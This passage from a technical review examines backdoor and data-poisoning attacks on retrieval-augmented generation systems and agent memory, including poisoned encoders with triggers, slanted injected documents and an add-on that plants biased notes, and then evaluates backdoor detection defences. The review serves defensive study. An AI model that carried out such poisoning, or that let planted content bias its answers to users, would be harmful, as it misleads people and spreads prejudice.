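| Text completion | TrojanRAG | 24.60 | 57.04 |
| Text completion | BiasRAG | 90.05 | 6.92 |
| Question answering | PoisonedRAG | 39.60 | 24.02 |
| Question answering | TrojanRAG | 45.34 | 27.44 |
| Question answering | BiasRAG | 75.09 | 12.67 |

The team repeated the test for religion, gender, age and race, and for stereotyped, toxic and derogatory language. Success rates for the target groups ranged from 68% to 89%. With Jews as the target group, the rates for Sikhs, Muslims and Hindus stayed below 10%.

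BiasRAG also worked with other language models, with success rates in one comparison of 63.9% for GPT-2, 80.1% for GPT-4 and 85.0% for LLaMA-2. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may be less likely to repeat a slanted document. The attack would still change which documents the system finds, because that happens before the language model receives anything.

### What the BiasRAG scores measure

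An answer counts as biased if it contains at least one word from a list. The success rate is the share of biased answers from the attacked system minus the share from a clean system. This comparison is sensible, but the list for stereotypes includes "honest", "friendly", "modern" and hundreds of other adjectives that are harmless in most sentences. A high score shows that the wording of the answers changed, but it is much weaker evidence that a reader would find them prejudiced. Bagwe and colleagues acknowledge that human ratings would make the results more reliable.

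The list is also hard to reconcile with the scores. The success rate for stereotypes about religion was 85.24%. Since the attacked system can use listed words in at most 100% of its answers, the clean system must have used them in fewer than 15%. Yet the list contains the word "religious", which one would expect in many ordinary answers about a religious group. Perhaps the team used a shorter list for each test than the one they published.

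BiasRAG's behaviour without the trigger is even less clear. The paper reports a score of 22.02% for questions about the target group and says that lower is better. If this is a success rate like the others, about a fifth of the answers gained biased wording when the backdoor should have been inactive. But the paper also calls the measure "clean accuracy", and in a later test a clean system scores 87.10% on it, which makes sense only for accuracy. Neither reading supports the claim that the system behaves normally without the trigger.

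BiasRAG lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 83.2% on text completion and from 78.9% to 71.1% on question answering. Without a trigger, the backdoored retriever found a correct document in its top five 82.2% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the clean retriever. The paper claims elsewhere that the loss is less than 0.6%, but all three losses above are larger. A developer who tested the downloaded encoder against a trusted one could well notice the eight-point drop in retrieval.

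Bagwe and colleagues say that the two phases amplify each other. The poisoned documents alone succeeded 59.20% of the time and the poisoned encoder alone 61.29%. If each worked independently, at least one would succeed about

$$1 - (1-0.592)(1-0.613) \approx 84\%$$

of the time. The measured 90.05% is somewhat higher, so there may be some amplification, but most of the gain is what two separate chances would give.

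### Fine-tuning and defences

A developer who downloads an encoder often trains it further on local data, which might erase the backdoor. Bagwe and colleagues report success rates of 59.2% after 10 steps of fine-tuning and 60.1% after 20, compared with 47.8% and 50.1% for TrojanRAG. They say the backdoor persists from a starting point of 59.2%, although their main result was 90.05%. Twenty steps is also a very short test, covering only 320 examples at the batch size the paper gives for training the retriever.

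The defence tests start from the same 59.2% success rate. The rate was 60.8% after rewriting the questions, 62.6% after filtering the documents and 57.2% after removing improbable text. None of the three defences lowered the rate by more than the variation between runs.

The result for rewriting is surprising, because paraphrasing had almost eliminated Long and colleagues' attack, and a meaningless token should be easier to remove than a grammatical error. One possible explanation is that the poisoned documents produced the bias without the trigger. The tests also started from a success rate of 59.2%, exactly that of the documents alone. If the team ran these tests without the poisoned encoder, the results would not show whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning or rewriting. The paper leaves this question open, but repeating the tests from the full attack would settle it.

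Bagwe and colleagues recommend further measures that they did not test, such as recording where each retriever came from, rating how trustworthy documents are, and checking finished answers for bias.

### Fairness scores and paired queries

An average fairness score can easily miss a bias that depends on a trigger. If $q$ is the share of test questions that contain the trigger, $b_t$ the rate of biased answers to those questions and $b_0$ the rate for the rest, the overall rate is

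$$b = (1-q)\,b_0 + q\,b_t$$

A standard benchmark is unlikely to contain the attacker's token. Without it, $q$ is zero and $b_t$ has no effect on the score. A few triggered questions would barely change the score. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions and 5% of the answers are normally biased. If 25 questions about the target group contain the trigger, and 95% of those get a biased answer, the overall rate rises only to 5.2%.

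Paired queries are more sensitive. A tester writes two questions that differ in one respect, such as the group they mention, and compares the results. Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this for RAG systems that no one had attacked. They paired each of 100 short texts with 21 versions that added a description of a person's race, gender, sexual orientation or age, which gave 2,100 pairs. Three small language models classified each text as positive, negative or neutral using four comments from a collection of online discussions, and the added description should have made no difference to the results.

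In 28.5% of the pairs, the number of toxic comments among the four retrieved ones changed before a language model was involved. The final answer changed in 18.0% of the pairs with Mistral-7B, 30.2% with Llama-3.2-3B and 33.0% with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B. Race accounted for almost half of the changes in every case.

Testing the retriever separately is useful because it shows that some of the instability starts there. Oliveira and colleagues' claim that retrieval is the main cause of the changed answers is doubtful, because the three systems used the same retriever and their rates still differed by 15 points. The large share for race also doesn't show that race has the strongest effect, because the 21 descriptions can't have been split evenly among the four categories.

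The procedure also doesn't include pairs in which the added phrase is neutral. Any extra phrase moves the question's vector and may change which comments the retriever returns. If "written by a keen gardener" changed the results in 25% of pairs, a rate of 28.5% for demographic descriptions would be unremarkable.

To find a backdoor like BiasRAG, pairs that differ only in the group are not enough. Without the trigger, both questions should get ordinary answers. Pairs that differ only in the trigger would reveal the change for the target group, but a tester who happened to choose another group would see almost nothing. The tester needs all four combinations. For groups $A$ and $B$, with the trigger ($t$) and without it ($0$), the backdoor appears in

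$$\Delta = (b_{A,t} - b_{A,0}) - (b_{B,t} - b_{B,0})$$

If the rate of biased answers is 95% for group $A$ with the trigger and 5% in the other three cases, $\Delta$ is 90 points. The test without the trigger gives a difference of zero.

Pairs of questions that differ only in wording could expose the grammatical backdoor in the same way. On SQuAD, adding grammatical errors to the questions raised the attack's success rate from 1.5% to 52.2%. But a tester would have to think to test grammar and have results from a trusted retriever for comparison, since errors make any search less accurate.

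A large difference could come from an attacker, the encoder's original training data or the corpus. The tester can narrow down the cause by replacing or removing parts of the system. If the difference disappears when the tester substitutes a trusted query encoder that works with the same document vectors, the original encoder is at least partly responsible. If it disappears when the tester removes recently added documents, those documents deserve a closer look.

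Some differences in the results for paired questions are also legitimate. A question about Hindu festivals should return different documents from one about Sikh festivals. A test that only checks whether the two answers match will miss a system that treats both groups equally badly. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that their method tests consistency between similar inputs and does not measure fairness across whole groups.

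### Controlling both the encoder and the documents

Both attacks require access to the retriever's training and to the corpus it later searches. Bagwe and colleagues argue that this access is realistic because developers assemble RAG systems from publicly available components. In their scenario, the attacker uploads a useful-looking encoder to a site such as Hugging Face, waits for downloads, and then places documents where the victim's system will collect them.

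Each step is plausible, but completing them all against the same victim is much harder. Download counts don't show who is using an encoder or for what. A system that searches a company's internal files may never collect anything from the public web. If one in a hundred suitable systems used the attacker's encoder and one in ten of those collected the documents, the attack would reach one system in a thousand.

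The trigger is a further obstacle for BiasRAG. Ordinary users don't type meaningless tokens, and an attacker who types one only changes their own answer. Bagwe and colleagues suggest that people might paste text with a hidden trigger, or that the attacker could use a common phrase. The common phrase is more worrying because it needs no cooperation from the user, but the paper lists the meaningless tokens as the triggers for its experiments. Long and colleagues' trigger avoids this problem because users make the errors themselves. However, their attack needs a fifth of the training pairs, far more than an outsider could normally contribute to someone else's dataset.

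However, one supplier might control both parts. Some companies sell search as a service that includes both the encoder and the document collection, and Bagwe and colleagues name such services as a way for poisoned documents to get in. A dishonest employee there would know which customers used the encoder. For an outsider, the documents are the easier target, and in the BiasRAG tests, poisoned documents alone were almost as effective as the poisoned encoder.

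## Skewed documents in the retrieval corpus and in agent memory

An attacker can use slanted documents like those in BiasRAG's second phase without modifying the retriever. These documents don't have to be false. A language model in a RAG system receives only a few documents per question, and its answer can shift if they are all slanted the same way, even if each one is reasonable.

A corpus might hold ten accurate documents on whether a town should build a bypass, five reporting benefits, such as quieter streets, and five reporting costs, such as lost farmland. Five documents chosen at random would split three to two, the closest possible to balance, 79% of the time, and would all be on the same side less than 1% of the time. But a search that returns five documents chooses them by their similarity to the question, so a question about how a bypass would help the town may bring up all five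 favourable ones.

Now someone adds five more favourable documents, all accurate and all closer to the wording of the question than the first ten. Two-thirds of the collection is favourable, but the ranking makes all five search results favourable. A random choice of five from the 15 documents would be all favourable only 8% of the time. This is a backdoor only in a loose sense, because no model has learned a rule.

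### Stereotyped documents without an attacker

In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) measured how a skewed collection affects answers when nobody is attacking the system. They gathered 64,142 one-sentence documents about gender, race, age and religion from nine datasets. The sentences come in pairs, such as a claim that women can't drive and the same claim about men, so the team could build one collection of stereotypes, one of reversed stereotypes and one of both.

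They tested 16 language models on BBQ, the bias benchmark from the BiasRAG experiments. Many BBQ questions lack the information needed to answer them. In one example, a man and a woman are late for a meeting, and the model has to say which of them was the secretary. The only correct answer is "unknown". The bias score for such questions is

$$\text{Diff-bias} = \frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}} - n_{\text{reversed}}}{n}$$

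where $n$ is the number of questions and the other two terms count the answers that follow the stereotype or its reverse. If a model gives 20 stereotyped answers, 8 reversed ones and 72 "unknown" answers to 100 questions, its score is 12%.

The system retrieved ten documents for each question. These are the gender scores in English for four of the models, in per cent:

| Model | No retrieval | Stereotypes only | Both kinds | Reversed only |
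|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.16 | 14.53 | 11.31 | 4.51 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.65 | 14.68 | 6.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | −0.45 | 12.21 | 5.80 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | 2.12 | 9.67 | 7.24 | 4.81 |

The stereotyped collection raised the bias score of all 16 models. Even Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored about zero without retrieval, rose to 12%. Zhang and colleagues write that the reversed collection lowered every model's score, but three of the 16 scored higher with it than with no retrieval. When the question did contain the answer, the choice of collection made much less difference.

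The effect also appeared in Chinese and Japanese, for which the team used machine translations of the English documents. Averaged over five models, the Chinese gender score rose from 8.96% without retrieval to 31.76% with stereotypes, and fell to −8.33% with reversed stereotypes. The Japanese gender score rose from 1.50% to 11.22% with stereotypes. The exception was age bias in Japanese, which was already 24.64% without retrieval and dropped slightly to 23.79% with stereotypes. The team found that translation sometimes lost the nuances of a stereotype, which may partly explain this.

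These documents make blunt claims that few readers would mistake for reliable information. The experiment therefore shows that skewed documents change answers, but not that subtle ones would do so as effectively.

### BRRA and its feedback loop

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification in RAG*, added an attacker. Their Bias Retrieval and Reward Attack (BRRA) injects documents that a program has refined to sound credible and to elicit a biased answer. The attacker can't alter the language model, but BRRA also changes the injected documents' vectors so that they lie closer to the question's, puts those documents first in the index, and rewrites the prompt that presents them to the model. These three steps require extensive access to the system, so the attacker is more like a dishonest employee of the company that runs it than someone who only publishes web pages.

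When the model gives a biased answer, BRRA also writes a new document based on it and adds that document to the collection, where later searches can find it. If every such document ranked near the top, five biased answers would be enough to fill a five-result list. A similar feedback loop could arise by accident in a system that saves its own answers and later searches them.

The team tested four models on questions from BBQ and on StereoSet, a fill-in-the-blank test of stereotypes. They measured the bias selection rate, the share of questions for which the model picks the stereotyped option. The gender column covers questions about favourable traits, such as being good at maths. The rates before and after the attack, in per cent, were:

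| Model | Age (StereoSet) | Race (StereoSet) | Gender (BBQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 → 70 | 35 → 50 | 33 → 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 → 60 | 35 → 50 | 13 → 60 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 5 → 50 | 25 → 50 | 5 → 53 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20 → 90 | 30 → 55 | 13 → 80 |

The paper doesn't give the number of test questions, but every StereoSet rate is a multiple of 5%, as would happen with 20 questions per test. If so, the attack changed between 9 and 14 answers about age, too many to be chance. For race, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 each gave only three more stereotyped answers, which could easily be chance. The tenfold increase in age bias that the paper reports for Qwen-2.5-32B may be a rise from one answer to ten.

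It is unclear whether the feedback loop contributed anything. Wang and colleagues compare answers before and after the whole attack, but they don't test the attack without the loop or measure its effect after each round. At least one injected document appeared in the results for every StereoSet question, so the original injected documents and their altered vectors might explain the entire effect. A simpler attack that only added documents raised GPT-4o-mini's rate on the gender questions from 33% to 57%, compared with 80% for BRRA. The difference could come from the loop, the altered vectors, the prompt or better-written documents.

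The team also tested a two-stage defence. The first stage repeats the search several times with random noise added to the question's vector, and favours documents that keep appearing. The second compares how much stereotyped and counter-stereotyped content the results contain, and adds an instruction to be fair that is stronger when the imbalance is greater. With both stages, GPT-4o-mini's rate was 50% on questions about favourable traits and zero on questions about unfavourable ones.

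However, the improvements reported in the paper imply starting rates of 57% and 50%. GPT-4o-mini had those rates under the simpler attack, but its rate under BRRA was 80% for both kinds of question. For the other three models, the implied starting rates range from 82% to 100% and don't match their BRRA results either. The defence may work against BRRA, but these figures don't establish that it does.

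### Passages that all argue one way

The attacker in Wu and Saxena (2025), *Epistemic Bias Injection*, has far less access. This attacker can publish passages where a RAG system might collect them, but doesn't know the system's encoder, other documents or language model. The attacker aims to shift the model's answer to an open question, such as whether to tighten carbon rules, with passages that are true but favour one side.

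To measure this, Wu and Saxena needed a number for how strongly a passage takes a side. They collect a few passages that argue different positions on the same question and turn them into vectors. Since the topic is the same, the biggest difference between these vectors should be the position each passage takes. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction $u$ along which the vectors vary most. The polarization score of any passage $d$ with vector $E(d)$ is then

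$$PS(d) = u^\top E(d)$$

Passages for and against a proposal should get scores on opposite sides of the average. The bias an attack introduces is the change in the average score of the retrieved passages, or in the score of the model's answer. For instance, five passages with scores of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 average zero. Replacing the first four with passages that score 0.2 would raise the average to 0.2.

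The score seems to work reasonably well. On 350 passages about 50 questions, it had a rank correlation of 0.91 with GPT-5.2's ratings of how strongly each passage supported or opposed the proposal. This check relies on another language model's judgement, although Wu and Saxena cite earlier work that compared such ratings with people's.

The main test used 452 controversial questions and 4,662 Wikipedia pages, and the system retrieved five passages per question. For each question, the attacker had a language model write articles from several viewpoints, then added one, five or ten passages that matched the most extreme article. With ten added passages and no defence, the attacker's material made up almost all of the results, and the share of relevant original passages that the search found fell from 64% to about 1%.

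The answers shifted in the direction the retrieved passages leaned. The shift was about the same size in Llama-3-8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1, so using a more capable model didn't help. The prompt told the models to think critically, but it also told them to reach their own conclusion instead of listing what the passages argued. A prompt that asked for the main arguments on each side, including any missing from the passages, might have produced smaller shifts.

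A change in polarization score doesn't measure how much a reader's opinion would change. Wu and Saxena didn't test this, but they cite user experiments in which an earlier attack, Topic-FlipRAG, influenced people's views. That attack required editing documents already in the collection.

The method's success also depends on the question. On the controversial questions, 86% to 88% of the injected passages were both slanted as intended and more relevant than the original ones. On a set of Reddit discussions with narrower questions, the share was 44% to 50%. Wu and Saxena expect the attack to be hardest where the facts are well established, because accurate passages that depart far from the consensus are difficult to write.

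### Opinions in an agent's memory

A skewed selection of documents can affect an AI agent for much longer if the agent takes notes. Personal agents such as OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own computer and handles tasks like email, keep a memory file that becomes part of the model's prompt. A biased note in that file can influence later tasks even if the agent runs no search.

In *MEMORY Wins All*, a preprint prepared for a 2027 conference, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027) tested whether social-media comments could bias an agent in this way. The agent summarises popular posts every day and saves some of what it finds to memory. Under those posts, the attacker writes comments giving an opinion on a product, a celebrity rumour, a policy or a politician. The attacker can't read the memory or message the agent, but the attack requires the user to install the attacker's add-on, which selects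 the comments the agent saves.

The attack depends on the add-on. In a version that summarised the same comments without giving the attacker's special treatment, only 3% to 22% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers favoured the attacker's side. In three of the four categories, this share was lower than when the model's memory was empty. The genuine comments evidently outweighed the planted ones.

Seo and colleagues measure success by the adversary-aligned response rate:

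$$\text{AAR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i = y_i]$$

Here $y_i$ is the position the attacker wants response $i$ to take, for (+1) or against (−1), and $s_i$ is the position the response actually takes, with 0 for neutral. The rate is the share of the $N$ responses in which the two match. GPT-5.4 judged the positions. Five of the researchers checked 5,160 of its judgements and corrected the 5.8% they disagreed with.

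When users asked for opinions or recommendations, six smaller models matched the attacker's side an average of 17.9% of the time with an empty memory and 97.9% with a poisoned one. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 41.8% to 91.0%. The tests pushed opposite sides of the same topics, so a model that always takes a side would match the attacker about half the time by chance. GPT-5.5's high starting rate therefore doesn't mean that its answers already favored the attacker's side.

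The team also gave the agents 120 emails to summarise, of which a third supported the topic, a third opposed it and a third were neutral. An accurate summary of a supportive email is also supportive, so a model unaffected by its memory would favour the topic in about 33.3% of its summaries. When the memory favoured the topic, between 73% and 100% of GPT-5.4 mini's summaries did too, depending on the category. GPT-5.5 was less affected, with rates as low as 50% for politics and 33.3% for celebrities, so the memory may have had no effect in the celebrity category.

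GPT-5.5 lost this advantage when it had to draft emails. If the user had expressed no view, at least 93.3% of the drafts from both models leaned towards the attacker's position. If the user had explicitly taken the opposite position, GPT-5.4 mini weakened it in 60% of drafts about products and about politicians, whereas GPT-5.5 did so in 86.7% to 100% of drafts in every category. Memory may have had more influence on drafts than on summaries because the model had to supply the arguments itself instead of following a source text.

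The model's prior knowledge also limits the effect. With an empty memory, the model accepted one of 200 well-known conspiracy claims about historical events. With notes that supported the claims, it accepted 28%. When the team replaced the famous names with invented ones, the figure rose to 63%. Prior knowledge therefore gave substantial but incomplete protection, and it can't help much with questions of taste or people the model knows little about.

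Some of this bias can arise without planted comments. The team took real Reddit discussions and saved either a summary of all the comments or only those on one side in the agent's memory. The agent's answers took that side 45.0% of the time with an empty memory, 55.0% with the full summary and 73.3% with the one-sided selection. The first increase could be due to chance, since the test covered only 120 discussions, but the second is too large for that.

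### Checking sources and single documents

A developer can check where a document came from before a system uses it. This could stop an unknown website from supplying all five results, or a stranger's comment from becoming a permanent note. Seo and colleagues reported their attack to OpenClaw. According to OpenClaw's automated review, the development version already labels memory entries from untrusted content and keeps them out of long-term memory. As of August 2026, the release that the review referred to did not include this protection.

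Checking a source helps only if the information used to check it is reliable. The attacker's add-on passed eight security scanners and the checks of OpenClaw's official marketplace, so marketplace approval is weak evidence that an add-on is safe. An attacker can also publish under several names, which would make a limit on results per source less effective. None of these four studies measured how much such a limit would help.

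Fact-checking can pass a misleading selection of passages because it tests each claim separately. Suppose ten trials of a drug produced three positive results and seven negative ones. Passages about the three positive trials can be entirely accurate, yet a reader who receives only those passages will think the drug works. Checking one passage at a time gives no reason to look for the seven missing results.

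Wu and Saxena ran their injected passages through WikiCheck, an automatic fact-checker that compares sentences with Wikipedia. About 70% of the sentences in both the injected and the original passages could not be verified. WikiCheck classified the rest, marking 73% to 79% of them as supported in the injected passages but only 63% in the original ones. A filter based on these results would remove more of the original material than of the attacker's.

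The test is weaker evidence that the injected passages were true. WikiCheck rejected over a third of the sentences it could check in the original Wikipedia pages, so it is unreliable on isolated sentences. Some of Wu and Saxena's examples of skewed answers also go beyond selective use of facts. One includes the claim that cryptocurrency has produced returns "far exceeding traditional markets", which is true only of some coins and some years.

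A filter can check for slant instead of falsehood. Seo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 examine each note as the agent saved it. The filter caught 82.1% of the notes from 7,000 planted comments, including 98.4% for politicians, 91.4% for celebrities, 69.3% for products and 63.0% for policies. It also flagged 5.6% of 1,000 harmless comments. Because all 1,000 were neutral, the test doesn't measure how often the filter would delete a sincere opinion that the user wanted the agent to remember.

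Even a low error rate causes many false alarms if attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 notes were planted, the filter would catch about 82 of them and wrongly flag about 554 of the others. If it judged ten planted notes about the same topic independently, at least one would get through 86% of the time. The real figure could be lower because the misses are unlikely to be independent. The team didn't measure how biased the agent remained after filtering.

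Rewriting the documents may work better than deleting them. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 turn the retrieved stereotypes into a short, neutral summary for the main model. This reduced GPT-3.5's gender score from 14.53% to 6.38% and that of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 24.01% to 18.30%. But a neutral summary of five accurate, one-sided passages would still lack the information that the search left out.

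### Diversifying the results and measuring their balance

Other defences compare the retrieved passages with one another. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a method from 1998, picks passages one at a time and penalises any that resemble those already chosen. Each candidate $d$ gets the score

$$\lambda\,\text{sim}(q,d) - (1-\lambda)\max_{d' \in C}\text{sim}(d,d')$$

where $q$ is the question, $C$ is the set of passages chosen so far and $\lambda$ sets the importance of relevance. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a passage with a relevance of 0.9 that closely resembles a chosen one (0.8) scores 0.05. A less relevant passage (0.7) that resembles it less (0.4) scores 0.15 and wins. SMART, a more recent method, also takes account of whether passages contradict each other.

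Such methods can select varied documents that all support the same side. For example, one article may argue for a bypass using accident figures and another using shop takings. MMR may choose both because they have little in common except their conclusion.

BiasDef, Wu and Saxena's own defence, measures the positions directly. It starts with the 20 most relevant passages and calculates their polarization scores. It then looks for the relevance level $t$ at which the scores of the passages below it, $q_L$, differ most from the scores of those above it, $q_R$:

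$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_t \text{KL}\left(q_L(\cdot\,;t)\,\|\,q_R(\cdot\,;t)\right)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two groups have the same mix of scores and grows as the mixes become more different. It is about 0.51 if the less relevant passages are evenly divided and 90% of the more relevant ones take the same side. BiasDef treats the passages above the cut-off as the attacker's, discards them and returns the five most relevant of the rest.

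The table compares the defences on the controversial questions. Query noise is the first stage of Wang and colleagues' defence. The first column of figures gives the highest ratio of injected to relevant original passages in the results. The second gives the range of losses of relevant passages during attacks, compared with a system with no defence and no attack. The last gives the average shift in the answers as a percentage of the shift with no defence, calculated from the ratios Wu and Saxena report.

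| Defence | Injected passages per relevant one | Relevant passages lost (%) | Remaining shift in answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 15–98 | 100 |
| Query noise | 20 | 22–98 | 95 |
| MMR | 0.85 | 47–65 | 68 |
| SMART | 0.86 | 42–65 | 60 |
| BiasDef | 0.4 | 6–25 | 16 |

Query noise barely reduced the shift. A short calculation suggests that in 768 dimensions, a common size for these vectors, random noise as long as the question's vector typically changes its match with a passage by only about 0.04, which is too little to displace passages with a clear lead. MMR and SMART kept out many injected passages but also lost around half of the useful ones.

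BiasDef did best, but it had advantages it might not have elsewhere. Wu and Saxena used polarization scores to choose the injected passages, to detect them and to measure the damage, and they tested BiasDef only against their own attack. They argue that a milder attack would be harder to detect but shift the answers less. This is plausible, but they did not test an attack adapted to the defence.

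BiasDef also makes retrieval worse when there is no attack, because it always picks a cut-off and discards the passages above it, which are the most relevant ones. On the original collection, this lowered the share of relevant passages found from 64% to 56%.

A defender who measures balance should look at more passages than the model receives. If a collection is evenly divided between two sides, five passages chosen at random will all take the same side about 6% of the time, so a one-sided set of five is hardly suspicious. For 20 passages, the chance is about two in a million. However, a real search doesn't choose passages at random. A question that asks only about benefits should return mostly passages about benefits, so a one-sided set is correct in that case.

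### When the evidence is lopsided

Retrieving stereotyped and other documents in roughly equal numbers doesn't guarantee a neutral answer. When Zhang and colleagues searched the collection that contained both stereotypes and reversed stereotypes, 48.6% of the retrieved documents were stereotyped, yet GPT-3.5's gender score rose from 5.16% without retrieval to 11.31%. With BM25 keyword search, the share of stereotyped documents was slightly lower, at 46.0%, but the score was higher, at 17.41%. The results may have been lopsided for some questions despite the balanced average, or the model may give more weight to statements that fit what it learned in training.

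On some questions, an even split is misleading. Suppose that 95 of 100 sound studies find a treatment safe and five report a problem. A system that forces its results to be half for and half against gives the five studies ten times the weight their number warrants. In Wu and Saxena's HPV vaccine example, the ordinary answer is that extensive trials support the vaccine's safety, and the skewed answer is that some experts have raised concerns. Forced balance would push the ordinary answer towards the skewed one, as the attacker wanted.

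Wu and Saxena avoid this problem by defining bias relative to what the search returned before the attack, rather than to an even split. A developer could similarly keep an earlier copy of the collection and look for sudden changes in the average score for a question. But this treats the old collection as correct. If a large new trial found that a treatment was dangerous, accurate reports of it would shift the score just as an attack would, and the developer would have to read the new documents to tell the difference.

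## Detecting a backdoor when the trigger statistic is unknown

Most of the checks described so far look at a particular statistic, such as word counts, image contrast or the positions documents take, and will probably miss a backdoor that uses a different one. General detection methods look for signs that many kinds of trigger should leave in a trained model. Each method depends on an assumption about what those signs are, and four methods from 2018 and 2019 illustrate the main assumptions.

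### Poisoned examples that stand apart inside the model

A backdoored network can give two pictures the same label for different reasons. It may label one picture "speed limit" because it has the features of a speed-limit sign, and another because it has the features of a stop sign plus a sticker. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for this difference in the last hidden layer, just before the output. They train a network on the suspect data, record that layer's activations for every training example and group the examples by label. They then reduce each example's activations to ten numbers and split each group in two with k-means, a standard clustering method.

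With 10% of the handwritten digits in MNIST poisoned, this method separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. The method also worked when one class contained sevens, eights and nines. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network did not need to learn the differences between digits that shared a label.

K-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable check was to retrain the network without one cluster and then have it classify the removed examples. The network mostly gave clean examples their existing label and poisoned examples the label of the class they came from. The silhouette score, which measures how well the two clusters separate, is a quicker check, but it was 0.09 for a class of warning signs both with and without poisoning.

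Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also assume that poisoned examples stand apart, but they score examples one by one. If $R(x_i)$ is the network's internal representation of example $x_i$, and $\hat{R}$ is the average for its label, the score is

$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i)-\hat{R})\cdot v\right)^2$$

where $v$ is the direction along which the representations vary most. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number that might be poisoned, and retrains the network.

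This works if the poisoned examples are numerous and distant enough to determine $v$. Tran and colleagues prove that it is sufficient to have

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average clean and poisoned representations, $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the examples with that label. At 5%, the averages must be about 11$\sigma$ apart, and at 1% about 24$\sigma$. The distance matters because a group of that share at distance $d$ adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ to the variance. At 5% and 11$\sigma$, this is nearly six times $\sigma^2$. At 2$\sigma$ it is only a fifth of $\sigma^2$, which ordinary variation can easily hide.

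On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images, or 5% of one class, were enough to plant a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. The method removed many, and often all, of the poisoned images, and after retraining, the trigger caused hardly more errors than it did in a clean network. The method failed when applied to raw pixels, so it depends on the network having learned to amplify the trigger. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies this assumption to models of computer code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses it to select examples for its own defence.

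### Small triggers and idle neurons

Neural Cleanse needs only the finished model and some correctly labelled samples. In *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the defender takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to every image. The search blends a pattern $\Delta$ into an image $x$ through a mask $m$:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

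The pattern replaces each pixel where the mask is 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. For most labels, the smallest pattern that produces the label should be large. A planted yellow square already produces the target label, so that label should need a pattern no bigger than the square. If nine labels need 90 to 120 pixels and the tenth needs 16, the tenth is probably a target label. The method therefore assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on almost any image and that most labels have no backdoor.

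A clean model can also contain an unusually small pattern. *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse flagged an unpoisoned network trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs.

Fine-pruning builds on Gu and colleagues' finding that some neurons became active only when the yellow square was present. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) run clean images through the network and record how active each neuron in the last convolutional layer is. They then delete neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and stop when accuracy on clean data has dropped by 4%. This cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for a face-recognition backdoor triggered by sunglasses, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

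Liu and colleagues then built an attack in which the same neurons handled clean and triggered inputs, which defeated pruning. Their full method therefore adds brief retraining on clean data. In some cases, pruning and retraining together removed the backdoor entirely and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4%. However, Wang, Yao and colleagues found that the method quickly damaged one of their traffic-sign networks.

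### Where a widespread statistic breaks the assumptions

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a small fixed pattern, and a contrast trigger most clearly breaks that assumption. The INK paper gives this as the reason Neural Cleanse missed its backdoor.

Fine-pruning has a different problem, because neurons that respond to contrast are also active on ordinary pictures, and deleting them would harm the network's normal performance. A neuron that responded only to extreme contrast might still look inactive and be pruned, because few clean pictures would activate it. But pruning also failed in the INK tests, so the backdoor probably didn't depend on such neurons alone.

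It is less clear whether poisoned examples can be separated from clean ones. In a clean-image attack, the relabelled birds and trucks still look like birds and trucks, which could separate them from real airplanes. But they also differ from one another, and contrast varies continuously, so there may be no clear gap between poisoned and clean examples. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned pictures belong to the target class, so their subject would not separate them. In Wenger and colleagues' tests with everyday objects, spectral signatures flagged most of the poisoned pictures, but activation clustering flagged very few.

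Clustering was no better at detecting weaknesses that nobody had planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* compared silhouette scores for sets of clean images and sets that also contained triggered ones. The two ranges overlapped, and many clean sets scored as more suspicious than the mixed ones.

Small triggers can also leave too little separation. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues' successful tests on the same dataset included single-pixel triggers, so the result may depend on how the defender measures separation.

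### Detector evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences and reports more than 3,000 new experiments. About 73% of the reviewed defences had been tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only 58% had been tested against an attacker who knew about the defence. The new experiments used five attacks, four network architectures and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet).

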